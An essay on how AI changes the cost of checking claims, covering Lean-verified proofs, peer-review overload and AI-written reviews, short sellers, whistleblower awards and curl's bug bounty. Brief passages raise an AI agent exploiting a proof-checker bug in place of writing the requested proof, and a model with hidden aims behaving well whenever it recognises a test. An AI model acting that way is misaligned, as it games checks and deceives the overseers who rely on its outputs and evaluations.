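AI can check claims as well as make them. The case for a shortage of verification capacity assumes that AI reduces the effort of making claims faster than the effort of checking them. In Kuhle's model of scarce attention, readers can check every author once AI makes checking easy enough. Mathematics has come closest to this.

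In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* recounts that after four years of review, a panel of twelve referees said it was 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and outsiders had confirmed it by the next day.

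### How a proof assistant works

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

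You can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, then regrouping their sum as (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which is even. Lean translates these steps into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then rejects the proof unless each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician or a chatbot, so readers don't need to rely on reputation.

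The kernel also differs from an AI judge, which may have learned the same errors as the model it is judging. The kernel applies fixed rules and is not trained on text. It can still have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

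People still have to check what a Lean proof assumes and what it proves. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, explains that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, rests on three standard axioms. An author can add others, and can even "prove" a theorem in one line by adding it as an axiom. This is easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Checking that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant is harder.

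Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* gives the example of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved it in six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, then pointed out that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved only the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that this version followed from a known result because Erdős had left out an important hypothesis in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem.

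### The cost of writing a formal proof

For years, most of the effort in checking a proof by computer went into translating it into code. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when the library already contains every concept it uses.

Those who did this work could also expect little reward. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, wanted a formal check of a theorem he was not entirely sure of. Johan Commelin thought this might take a year or more. The mathematical community would benefit from greater certainty, but most of the burden would fall on Commelin. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had worried the rest of the mathematical world would just shrug, since Scholze had already proved the theorem. He went ahead after Scholze agreed to vouch publicly for the work's importance.

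AI now does much of the translation. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the post, is a mathematician at Imperial College London and had been formalizing a more modern proof himself. An AI company's internal project is little evidence of what a university would have to pay. But *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formally verify their own results.

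Authors now have a private reason to pay for formalizing their proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation, and says that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Although a check that the author pays for is normally suspect, the author can pay for the expensive translation into a formal proof without influencing the verdict, because anyone can run the kernel on the finished file.

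### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) estimates that about 45% of them, or about 325, came with some Lean code. That would leave about 400 for people to check in other ways. By 12 November, three of those 400 had been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only the errors found in five weeks, and it is unclear how many of the papers anyone had read closely.

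The Lean code does not settle the other 325 by itself. Buzzard argues that it provides important evidence, but that when an AI has written it, people first need to test whether:

- the formal statement is the right one
- the code compiles
- the code proves exactly that statement
- the proof exploits a flaw in Lean

In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet done these tests systematically. Machines can do most of the work for the last three, but the first requires someone who knows the subject. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within about a day of its release, while hundreds of less famous results were still unchecked after five weeks. The free-riding argument predicts such delays for results that matter a little to many people, but they could also mean that few of the results are worth a specialist's time.

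### What others have confirmed about the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. Mathematicians use these points to estimate how many prime numbers are below a given size. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's release, states "full confidence" in the proof and answers Buzzard's four questions.

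| Question | What the communities report |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched |
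| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof |

The first answer is especially convincing because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) did not write their formal statement of the hypothesis to fit the AI proof. They had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran his own checks and published a detailed log. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some of his additional runs, including a repeat check with Lean's standard kernel, were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors. Xataka reports that he put the chance of an error at "approximately zero". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's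 *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

In their statement, the communities certify only the classical hypothesis. According to the Russian report, checks also covered a generalized version for a family of related functions, but not broader classes. Alpöge predicts that his method will extend to some of those classes.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge admits that he does not follow all of its arguments. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human fully follows them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the institute has not decided whether a proof so dependent on AI qualifies.

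A shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since appeared. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) credits a team of mathematicians with it, while the newsletter thezvi credits Anthropic and Claude. Others can run it through the same checkers to see whether it is correct without knowing who shortened it, though it is still long for a person to read.

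On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician announced a rival one by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that mathematicians are still working through Masullo's 900-page draft. Comparing this with the single day for Alpöge's proof exaggerates the advantage of formal proof, because Masullo's draft is incomplete and no method could confirm it yet.

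### Who paid for the one-day check

One of the independent checkers, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, or about 37 thread-hours. At an assumed price of 5 cents per thread-hour, that is less than $2. The low price depends on earlier work by the people who built Mathlib and wrote the checkers, all of which anyone can use for free.

Donors and volunteers supported part of this. A nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, develops the language, and according to Lean's website, it received its largest donation to date from Amazon in July 2026. Community members provided resources for the Riemann checks. Joachim Breitner, a programmer who works on Lean, created one of the checkers, con-leche, after starting leave before his first child was born. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), he writes that having no particular assignment encouraged him to pursue more experimental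 ideas. Lean is therefore a public good that people did provide, though partly because one contributor happened to have free time.

AI could also damage this shared resource. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that a rushed effort would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. For example, if an AI adds a slightly wrong definition to a library, every later proof that uses it may pass the kernel and still be about the wrong object.

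### Bugs that a machine can confirm

Breitner wrote a new checker because AI had become very good at finding bugs. For years people had found very few bugs in Lean that could let a false proof through. In 2026 discoveries spiked briefly in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

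The discoveries led to better checkers. Lean's developers encouraged more people to write their own, and a public comparison now lists 36. But checkers that all implement Lean's logic would share any flaw in that logic, a form of correlated error. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, address this, each with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

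AI is well suited to finding bugs of this kind because a claim to have found one is easy to test. The finder submits a "proof" that 0 = 1, and anyone can check whether the kernel accepts it. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of computer time. False alarms in ordinary software can take much longer to rule out. Suppose an AI reports 100 bugs in a program, 10 of them real, and an expert needs an hour to investigate each report. She spends 10 hours for each real bug. If every report has to include an input that makes the program fail, a machine can try all 100 inputs, and she needs to read only the reports whose inputs work. That could cut her time to one hour per real bug, though she would miss any real bugs the AI could not trigger.

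Running tests can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. A formal proof can show that a program always does what it should, if there is an exact description of what that is. Encryption algorithms have such descriptions, and according to Lean's website, Microsoft Research has reported using Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. A hospital's appointment system usually doesn't have one, so it can pass every test and still give an urgent patient a late appointment because nobody wrote down how to rank urgency. A reviewer has to notice such omissions, and she has more code to check for them as AI writes more.

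### Papers that rest on data

Taylor's method works for papers whose main claims are theorems. Most research papers depend on data, and they can be checked by reproduction, which means rerunning the original code on the original data, or by replication, which means collecting new data to test the same claim. If the authors share their data and code, an AI agent can attempt a reproduction and compare every number with the published tables. This can reveal a copying mistake or a program that does not produce the reported result. But a successful rerun does not show that the study took place, because a paper mill can invent a dataset and supply code that reproduces its tables.

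An AI can also search a paper for errors without the data, but an author or specialist has to investigate each flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and an AI flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 papers correctly and 95 wrongly. If each flag takes two hours to investigate, people spend 270 hours to confirm 40 errors, or just under 7 hours per error. Giving all 1,000 papers the same two-hour check would take 40 hours per error, even if it caught all 50. The AI is therefore useful, even though authors and specialists would spend about 70% of the 270 hours investigating sound papers.

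### Claims that remain expensive to check

The cheapest checks depend on an exact specification, a runnable test or access to the data.

| What the checker has | Example | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | A theorem or an encryption algorithm | Whether the specification says what they meant |
| Runnable test | A reported bug that makes a program fail | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
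| Data and code | A published statistical result | Whether the data are genuine and the method suits the question |

Many claims about AI come with no formal rule, advance test or relevant data to check them against. When a chatbot recommends a long treatment for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, no formal rule defines the right answer, nobody can try the treatment in advance, and there may be no data on similar patients. A developer's claim that its model is safe to release is also hard to specify. Outsiders can test particular requests, but even thousands of harmless answers would not prove the claim. The claim that a model has no hidden aims is even harder to check, because a model that had them might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

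Other claims are hard to check only because the developer controls access to the evidence. Suppose a company says that its chatbot rarely gives dangerous medical advice. If the company had to let an outside evaluator analyse a random sample of the conversations, with patients' names removed, pharmacists could estimate the error rate from a few hundred answers.

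## Volunteer checking under the load of AI-generated content

Volunteers do much of the checking that nobody pays for. Wikipedia's editors correct its articles, programmers on Stack Overflow answer one another's questions in public, and researchers review papers for journals and conferences. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under misleading posts. People keep doing this work as long as the load is manageable, others recognize their work, and everyone can use the result.

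AI can reduce the number of volunteers as well as add to their work, because many volunteers start out as readers and chatbots can draw readers away. Suppose a reference site has a million readers a month, one in 10,000 becomes an editor each month, and editors stay for 20 months on average. The site then has 2,000 editors. If chatbots answer 30% of the readers' questions and those readers stop visiting, the number of editors eventually falls to 1,400. If AI also doubles the amount of new text to check, each editor has nearly three times as much to do. Traffic would fall as soon as the readers left, but the number of editors would take years to fall to 1,400.

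X's Community Notes depends on raters as well as writers. A note appears only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other both find it helpful, so an accurate note can stay hidden because too few people from one side have rated it. X has let AI systems write notes since 2025, but human raters still decide which ones appear. AI writers can cover posts that no volunteer has covered, but their notes also compete with volunteers' notes for raters' time.

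### Questions that left Stack Overflow

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) measured how Stack Overflow changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kallel and El Louadi report that the team compared the site with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a slump across all programming forums would have shown up in the comparison group too. Over six months, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to that group. Kallel and El Louadi add that the number has kept falling since, to levels last seen years earlier.

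Stack Overflow's records contain only what people post, so they can't show whether programmers now work through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. Such a move would matter for checking even if people reasoned as much as before. When a chatbot gives a programmer a wrong answer in private, no passing expert can correct it, and the next person with the same problem can't find the correction. The loss is greater for new questions, whose public answers could have helped thousands of people, than for questions the site had already answered ten times.

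### More papers per reviewer

Conferences publish better figures on their load than most volunteer projects do. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts the 2026 figure at 30,709. It estimates that reviewers spent 184,000 hours on those submissions, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review, and that three-quarters of those hours went to papers the conference rejected.

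The number of reviewers has grown more slowly than the number of submissions. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main conferences on language technology, gives figures in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). Between its January and May cycles, submissions rose by 62%, to 17,087, but reviewers by only 23%, to 10,636. The number of qualified area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, rose from 1,415 to 1,424. The organizers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions. They refused requests for a lighter load because they could not find volunteers to take over the work.

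Much of this work is therefore no longer voluntary. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, requires each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer, and may reject all of a reviewer's papers if she fails in her duties. Compulsion addresses free-riding by authors who are able to review, but it can't give expertise to those who lack it. ICLR, a third such conference, reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer for the conference.

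*Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) points out that researchers earn tenure and promotion by publishing and get almost nothing for reviewing. An author who uses AI to write a second paper gets most of the benefit, while several strangers do the extra reviewing.

### How noisy reviewing attracts submissions

Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model what happens next. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of a field's papers. Authors have an imperfect sense of how good their own papers are, and submit only if

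reward from publication × chance of acceptance > cost of submitting

When reviewers are accurate, weak papers have little chance of acceptance, so people don't submit them. As reviewing becomes less accurate, that chance rises and more people submit weak papers. The journal then has to give its best reviewers more work or turn to less qualified ones, which makes reviewing even less accurate.

The table shows the results of their equations for a journal that can publish 20% of all papers. In the first column, reviewers judge a paper as accurately as its author does. In the second, the reviewers' typical random error is twice as large.

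| Share of authors who submit | Accurate reviews | Noisier reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting costs a fifth of the reward | 55% | 66% |
| Submitting costs a tenth of the reward | 74% | 90% |

Halving the effort of preparing a paper, as AI might, increases submissions here more than doubling the noise does. With both changes, nearly everyone submits, though the journal publishes no more papers than before.

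Kuhle cites this work as showing that peer review can collapse. Bergstrom and Gross mention that possibility in their preprint but think it unlikely under reasonable settings. In most cases, the loop makes an increase in submissions larger and longer-lasting, and the system then settles at a heavier load.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that a heavier load makes reviewing worse. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same sample of papers. Reviewing was very noisy both times, with the second committee rejecting about half of the papers that the first had accepted. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) notes that the rate of disagreement was the same in both years, even though the conference had five times as many submissions in 2021. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since AI became able to write papers and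 reviews.

### Reviews that AI wrote

An overloaded reviewer can also give the job to a chatbot. In late 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission, and asked for help on social media. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, which makes AI detectors, responded. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) quotes Pangram's estimate that AI had written about 21% of the conference's reviews in full, and notes that the estimate was not peer-reviewed. Older estimates for major AI conferences, quoted in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of review text.

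These shares depend heavily on the detector. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used the MELD detector, which flagged roughly 45% of ICLR's 2026 reviews. It also flagged 40% of a set of human reviews that an AI had only polished for language, so the 45% mixes reviewers who delegated their judgment with reviewers who wanted better English. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews, told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely AI-written, and let the chairs decide whether a review was poor.

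Gusev also had an AI model list the problems that each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. He measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they shared divided by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. Reviews listed slightly more problems in 2027, but a third review added only 5.5 new problems to the first two, about a tenth fewer than the 6.1 it added a year earlier.

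Reviews that the detector flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. This fits the evidence that AI models share errors, but overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a chatbot and written them up themselves, which no text detector would find. The measurement also relies on an AI model to find the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews, and people checked only how well it found them. AI systems also wrote all of the study's code and text. With three other models, the level of overlap differed but the direction of change was the same.

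More overlap would do no harm if reviewers had become better at noticing the most serious flaws. The records can't show whether they had, because they contain what reviewers wrote, not which flaws the papers had. Gusev also describes a randomized trial at ICML in 2026, in which AI use was banned for one group of papers and reviewers and allowed within limits for another. Scores and decisions were almost the same in both groups. This is mildly reassuring about permitting AI, but it doesn't show whether either group caught more errors.

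### Sending the work elsewhere

arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, restricted two kinds of paper in October 2025. After a surge of AI-generated submissions, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Such papers are especially easy for AI to write, since they don't need new experiments. But the rule moves the checking from arXiv to the journals and conferences that are short of reviewers. Kuhle has a further objection, which is that an open server can preserve work that referees wrongly reject, and the requirement gives this up.

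NeurIPS moved some of the work of checking back to authors. Its 2026 position paper track required authors to write the text themselves, on the grounds that submitting AI-written text leaves reviewers to verify it. Using Pangram's detector and the authors' declarations, the chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. For another 123, they asked for proof, such as a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI's edits.

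Using an AI detector to reject papers saves reviewers' time, but it tests only whether AI wrote a paper, not whether the paper is correct. The chairs set cautious thresholds, and in their trials the detector passed every text that AI had only copy-edited, but the trials used only ten text samples. An author whose paper is rejected because of a detector's result also has no easy way to refute it.

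### Fees, limits and AI triage

A submission fee would discourage some weak papers, as the effort of writing them used to. Bergstrom and Gross warn that it would also favor authors whose institutions can pay, and that a journal that charged more than its rivals might lose its best authors. They see more promise in paying reviewers, since a journal could then recruit more of them when submissions rise. But people who had reviewed out of duty might compare the payment with what their time is worth and stop.

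For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, and to one if no author on the paper is qualified to review. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the second rule and found that it saved about 4% of reviewing hours, while three-quarters of the papers it blocked came from the newest authors. The simulation probably makes the rule look worse than it is, because it assumes that newcomers' papers are as good as anyone else's. ICLR reports that, of the 2026 papers with no author qualified to review, it rejected a quarter before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. The conference acknowledges that the rule gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher who did none of the work.

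Identity checks make such rules harder to evade. ICLR moderates new author profiles that lack an institutional email address, which can take up to two weeks. But a verified author can still submit a worthless paper, and the names collected can leak. During the 2026 reviews, someone exploited a flaw in the submission system and released the identities of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed.

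Arbuzov and colleagues would instead change how conferences use their reviewers' time. In their design, an AI first turns away the least-ready fifth of papers. Authors then rank short summaries of one another's papers, and only the best 300 of every 1,000 submissions get three full reviews. This takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6, and in their simulation it accepts strong papers more reliably. Most of the saving comes from the ranking, since dropping the AI raises the time only to 3.8 hours. The simulation assumes that the AI and the readers of summaries judge about as accurately as a full review does. Nobody has measured whether they do, and a paper with a hidden error could still have an excellent summary.

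Even a narrow automated check leaves work for people. ICLR used software to look for references to publications that don't exist. The software raised many false alarms, for example over translated titles, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

### Keeping the checks that people already make

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for sharing the checks that researchers already do. One reader tests a lemma, another runs the code, and a third finds an unfair comparison, but their notes stay private and later readers repeat the work. The system would attach each check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper. It would also label how deep the check went, on a scale that runs from a note on relevance, through reruns and replication, to successful use in later work, so that 50 quick endorsements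 would not outweigh one careful audit.

Contributors would record their own view before seeing anyone else's, to keep judgments independent. The organizers would verify contributors' identities but let them use pseudonyms in public. The system would direct people towards claims that are important, uncertain and neglected, and give less weight to checkers who share a laboratory or an AI model. Contributors could cite their checks as research outputs.

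The idea addresses wasted effort more than the shortage of experts. If testing a lemma takes three hours and writing up the result takes 20 minutes, the next reader could save nearly three hours. But the first reader spends those 20 minutes for other people's benefit, so she may leave the result in her notes unless employers count such records when they hire and promote. If employers do count them, some researchers may use AI to mass-produce records, and Zong and Zhang accept that the system would fail if it rewarded volume over evidence.

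## Short sellers, whistleblower awards and bounties: evidence on paying for exposed errors

Volunteers usually earn nothing for the errors they find, but some people make money from exposing them. A short seller profits when a company's share price falls, an employee who reports fraud may receive part of the money the government recovers, and a software company may pay a bounty to anyone who reports a security flaw. None of these payments requires collecting money from the many people who benefit. But they give people a reason to exaggerate or invent errors.

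### How a refutation earns money on the stock market

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, largely because it claims that its AI system reads X-rays better than radiologists. An analyst spends $30,000 testing the system and finds that the claim is false. She borrows 10,000 shares, sells them for $500,000 and publishes her evidence. The price falls to $40, so she buys 10,000 shares for $400,000 and returns them to the lender. After paying for the research and, say, $5,000 to borrow the shares, she keeps $65,000.

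This works only if a short seller can trade an asset whose price depends on the claim. No such asset exists for a chatbot's answer about pantoprazole. The claim also has to matter to the company as a whole. If a refutation reduces the value of a $3 trillion company by $3 billion, its share price falls by 0.1%, and a short seller with a $10 million position earns $10,000.

The informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model profit by keeping what they know to themselves. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, describe small traders who publish their evidence that a share is overvalued. They have too little money to push the price down themselves, so they try to persuade the share's owners to sell. In 124 US campaigns between 2006 and 2011, investors looked up more of the targets' official filings, existing shareholders sold, and prices fell. The traders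 therefore had a private reason to give away research that anyone could use. But prices can also fall because investors believe a false report, so the falls do not show that the accusations were right.

### A pilot that made short selling easier

The prospect of a short seller's report may also make companies more honest. In a pilot from 2005 to 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, exempted about a third of the companies in a 3,000-company index from rules that restricted short selling while a share price was falling. Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that the exempted companies manipulated reported earnings less during the pilot and as much as before once it ended. Frauds they had begun before the pilot were also more likely to be discovered.

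Many other researchers have used the same pilot to study different outcomes. Chen, Da and Huang used it in *Arbitrage Trading* to test when hedge funds' trades predict share returns. *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* used it to study mispricing, but excluded Nasdaq-listed companies because the old restriction had barely affected them.

Reusing an experiment in this way produces false discoveries. If 20 teams each test an outcome that short selling does not affect, and their tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds an effect at the usual 5% significance level. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) concluded that many published results from the pilot may be false positives. The finding about earnings is plausible, but it would be more convincing if it also held for a different rule change.

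### Squeezes, lawsuits and the case against Andrew Left

A short seller can be right and still lose money. *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey by Gromb and Vayanos, lists the obstacles such traders face, including risk, the price of borrowing shares, and limits on credit and capital. If the X-ray company's shares rise to $70 before investors accept the analyst's evidence, she has lost $200,000. Her broker may demand more collateral, and if she can't supply it, she has to buy the shares back, which pushes the price up further in what traders call a short squeeze. In January 2021 shares in the retailer GameStop rose from under $20 to almost $350. Anyone who sold a share short at $20 and bought it back at the peak lost about $330.

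The company may also sue. A 20% chance of a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend is an expected cost of $100,000, more than the $65,000 the analyst hoped to keep. Big investors can spread such risks over many trades, but a small research firm may drop the project.

A short seller who closes her position within hours of publishing a report needs investors to believe it only until then. This issue was central to the prosecution of Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research. In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by moving share prices with his commentary and quickly trading on the movement.

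In one of the trades, in November 2018, Left bet that the chipmaker Nvidia's share price would rise. He bought options, then announced that Citron was buying the shares and expected them to reach $165 before $120. The shares were trading at about $144. Less than two hours later, with the price at $150 to $151, he sold everything he had bought before the announcement, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the shares fell back to $144.

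Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* notes that the case against Left did not rest on his reports being untrue, and that regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud. Left had disclosed that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he knew he would trade and should have said so. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that other short sellers now warn readers more explicitly that they may close their positions immediately. The conviction is not final. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects* says that the court was due to hear Left's request for a new trial on 1 December 2026, with sentencing set for 8 December.

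In Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Yale accounting professor Frank Zhang said the verdict would scare short sellers into silence. Requiring short sellers to hold their positions for months would tie their income more closely to whether they were right, but it would also expose them to squeezes for longer and make some accurate reports unprofitable. Requiring them to disclose when they plan to sell seems a less burdensome safeguard.

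Supply also depends on a few people. Nathan Anderson closed Hindenburg Research, one of the best-known short-selling firms, in January 2025. He cited the intensity of the work and said no particular threat prompted the decision. In August 2024 the firm had published a critical report on Super Micro Computer, a maker of AI servers. Law Street Media reports that in November 2026, almost two years after Hindenburg closed, Super Micro acknowledged an SEC subpoena about matters first raised in that report. The subpoena does not prove that the report was right.

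### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Short sellers work mostly from outside a company, while employees can see the evidence directly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. In their 2007 draft, they gave the following shares.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
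|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

The figures changed before publication. Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) gives 17% for employees, 14.5% for short sellers, 13.8% for analysts and 6.6% for the SEC. The share for short sellers is the least certain, since the 2007 draft called them surprisingly infrequent whistleblowers, as quoted in *paradox of whistle blowing* by the blogger hicksian (2008). In both versions, employees come first and no group dominates. The figures cover only exposed frauds, so they cannot show how many each group missed.

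Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the paper's conclusion that employees seem to lose by speaking up, except when they can bring a *qui tam* suit. These suits let a private person sue on behalf of the US government over false claims for public money and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. An employee who exposes $20 million of false bills could receive $3 million or more.

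Whistleblower awards seem to work. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblower suits are often possible, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues, compared with 14% in industries where such suits are not. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap. The awards also did not increase frivolous suits. One likely reason is that a lawsuit takes evidence, a lawyer and years of effort, which discourages people from suing on a guess.

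In 2010 Congress extended whistleblower awards to securities fraud. The SEC can now pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million. An employee of an AI company who knows that the company misled investors about its test results could qualify. Such an award gets around the company's control over access to its information, because the employee already has that access.

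### The arithmetic of cheap guesses

Bounties usually lack the barrier that a lawsuit provides. A reporter gains on average from submitting if

chance that the report is valid × reward > cost of preparing it

Suppose a software project pays $500 for each confirmed security flaw. With an AI system, someone can produce a plausible report for $1. Even if only 1% of reports are valid, each report earns $5 on average, a profit of $4. If the project's experts need three hours to assess each one, they spend 300 hours for every real flaw. The reporter doesn't pay for that time, so he has no financial reason to stop.

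A deposit would change his decision. In the table, each reporter deposits $10 and loses it if the report is invalid. The careful reporter spends $100 on each report and is right half the time.

| Average gain per report | Guesser | Careful reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deposit | $4 | $150 |
| With a $10 deposit | −$5.90 | $145 |

Any deposit above about $4 makes guessing unprofitable. But even a small deposit can exclude a student without a credit card, and a project that keeps the money has a reason to reject valid reports. The project could remove that reason by giving the deposits to charity.

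A reputation rule can achieve the same result without a payment. If the project bans an account after its first invalid report, the guesser can expect to earn about $4 from each account before losing it. The rule stops him only if the money and trouble of opening a new account outweigh that $4. Banning accounts after one mistake would also exclude half the careful reporters at their first attempt, so a sensible rule would allow some failures.

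### What happened when curl stopped paying

The curl project is the best-documented case of a bounty burdened by AI-written reports. Its free program transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project checked reports at the time. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, worked with a security team of seven experienced maintainers. They took from hours to several days to assess a report, and usually more than one person was involved. The project had received almost 600 reports in over six years, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

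By then, many of the reports curl received came from people who had pasted in chatbot output. *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (Rudra, 2026) recounts that seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and none described a vulnerability. The project ended its bounty at the end of the month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". But Stenberg also knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

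At the same time, curl moved its security reporting from HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Reports fell sharply, but in *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether the new platform had contributed, so the drop can't be credited to the end of payments alone. He called the move a mistake because GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, and curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. He also asked for systems that could limit how often people submit reports and set a minimum account age.

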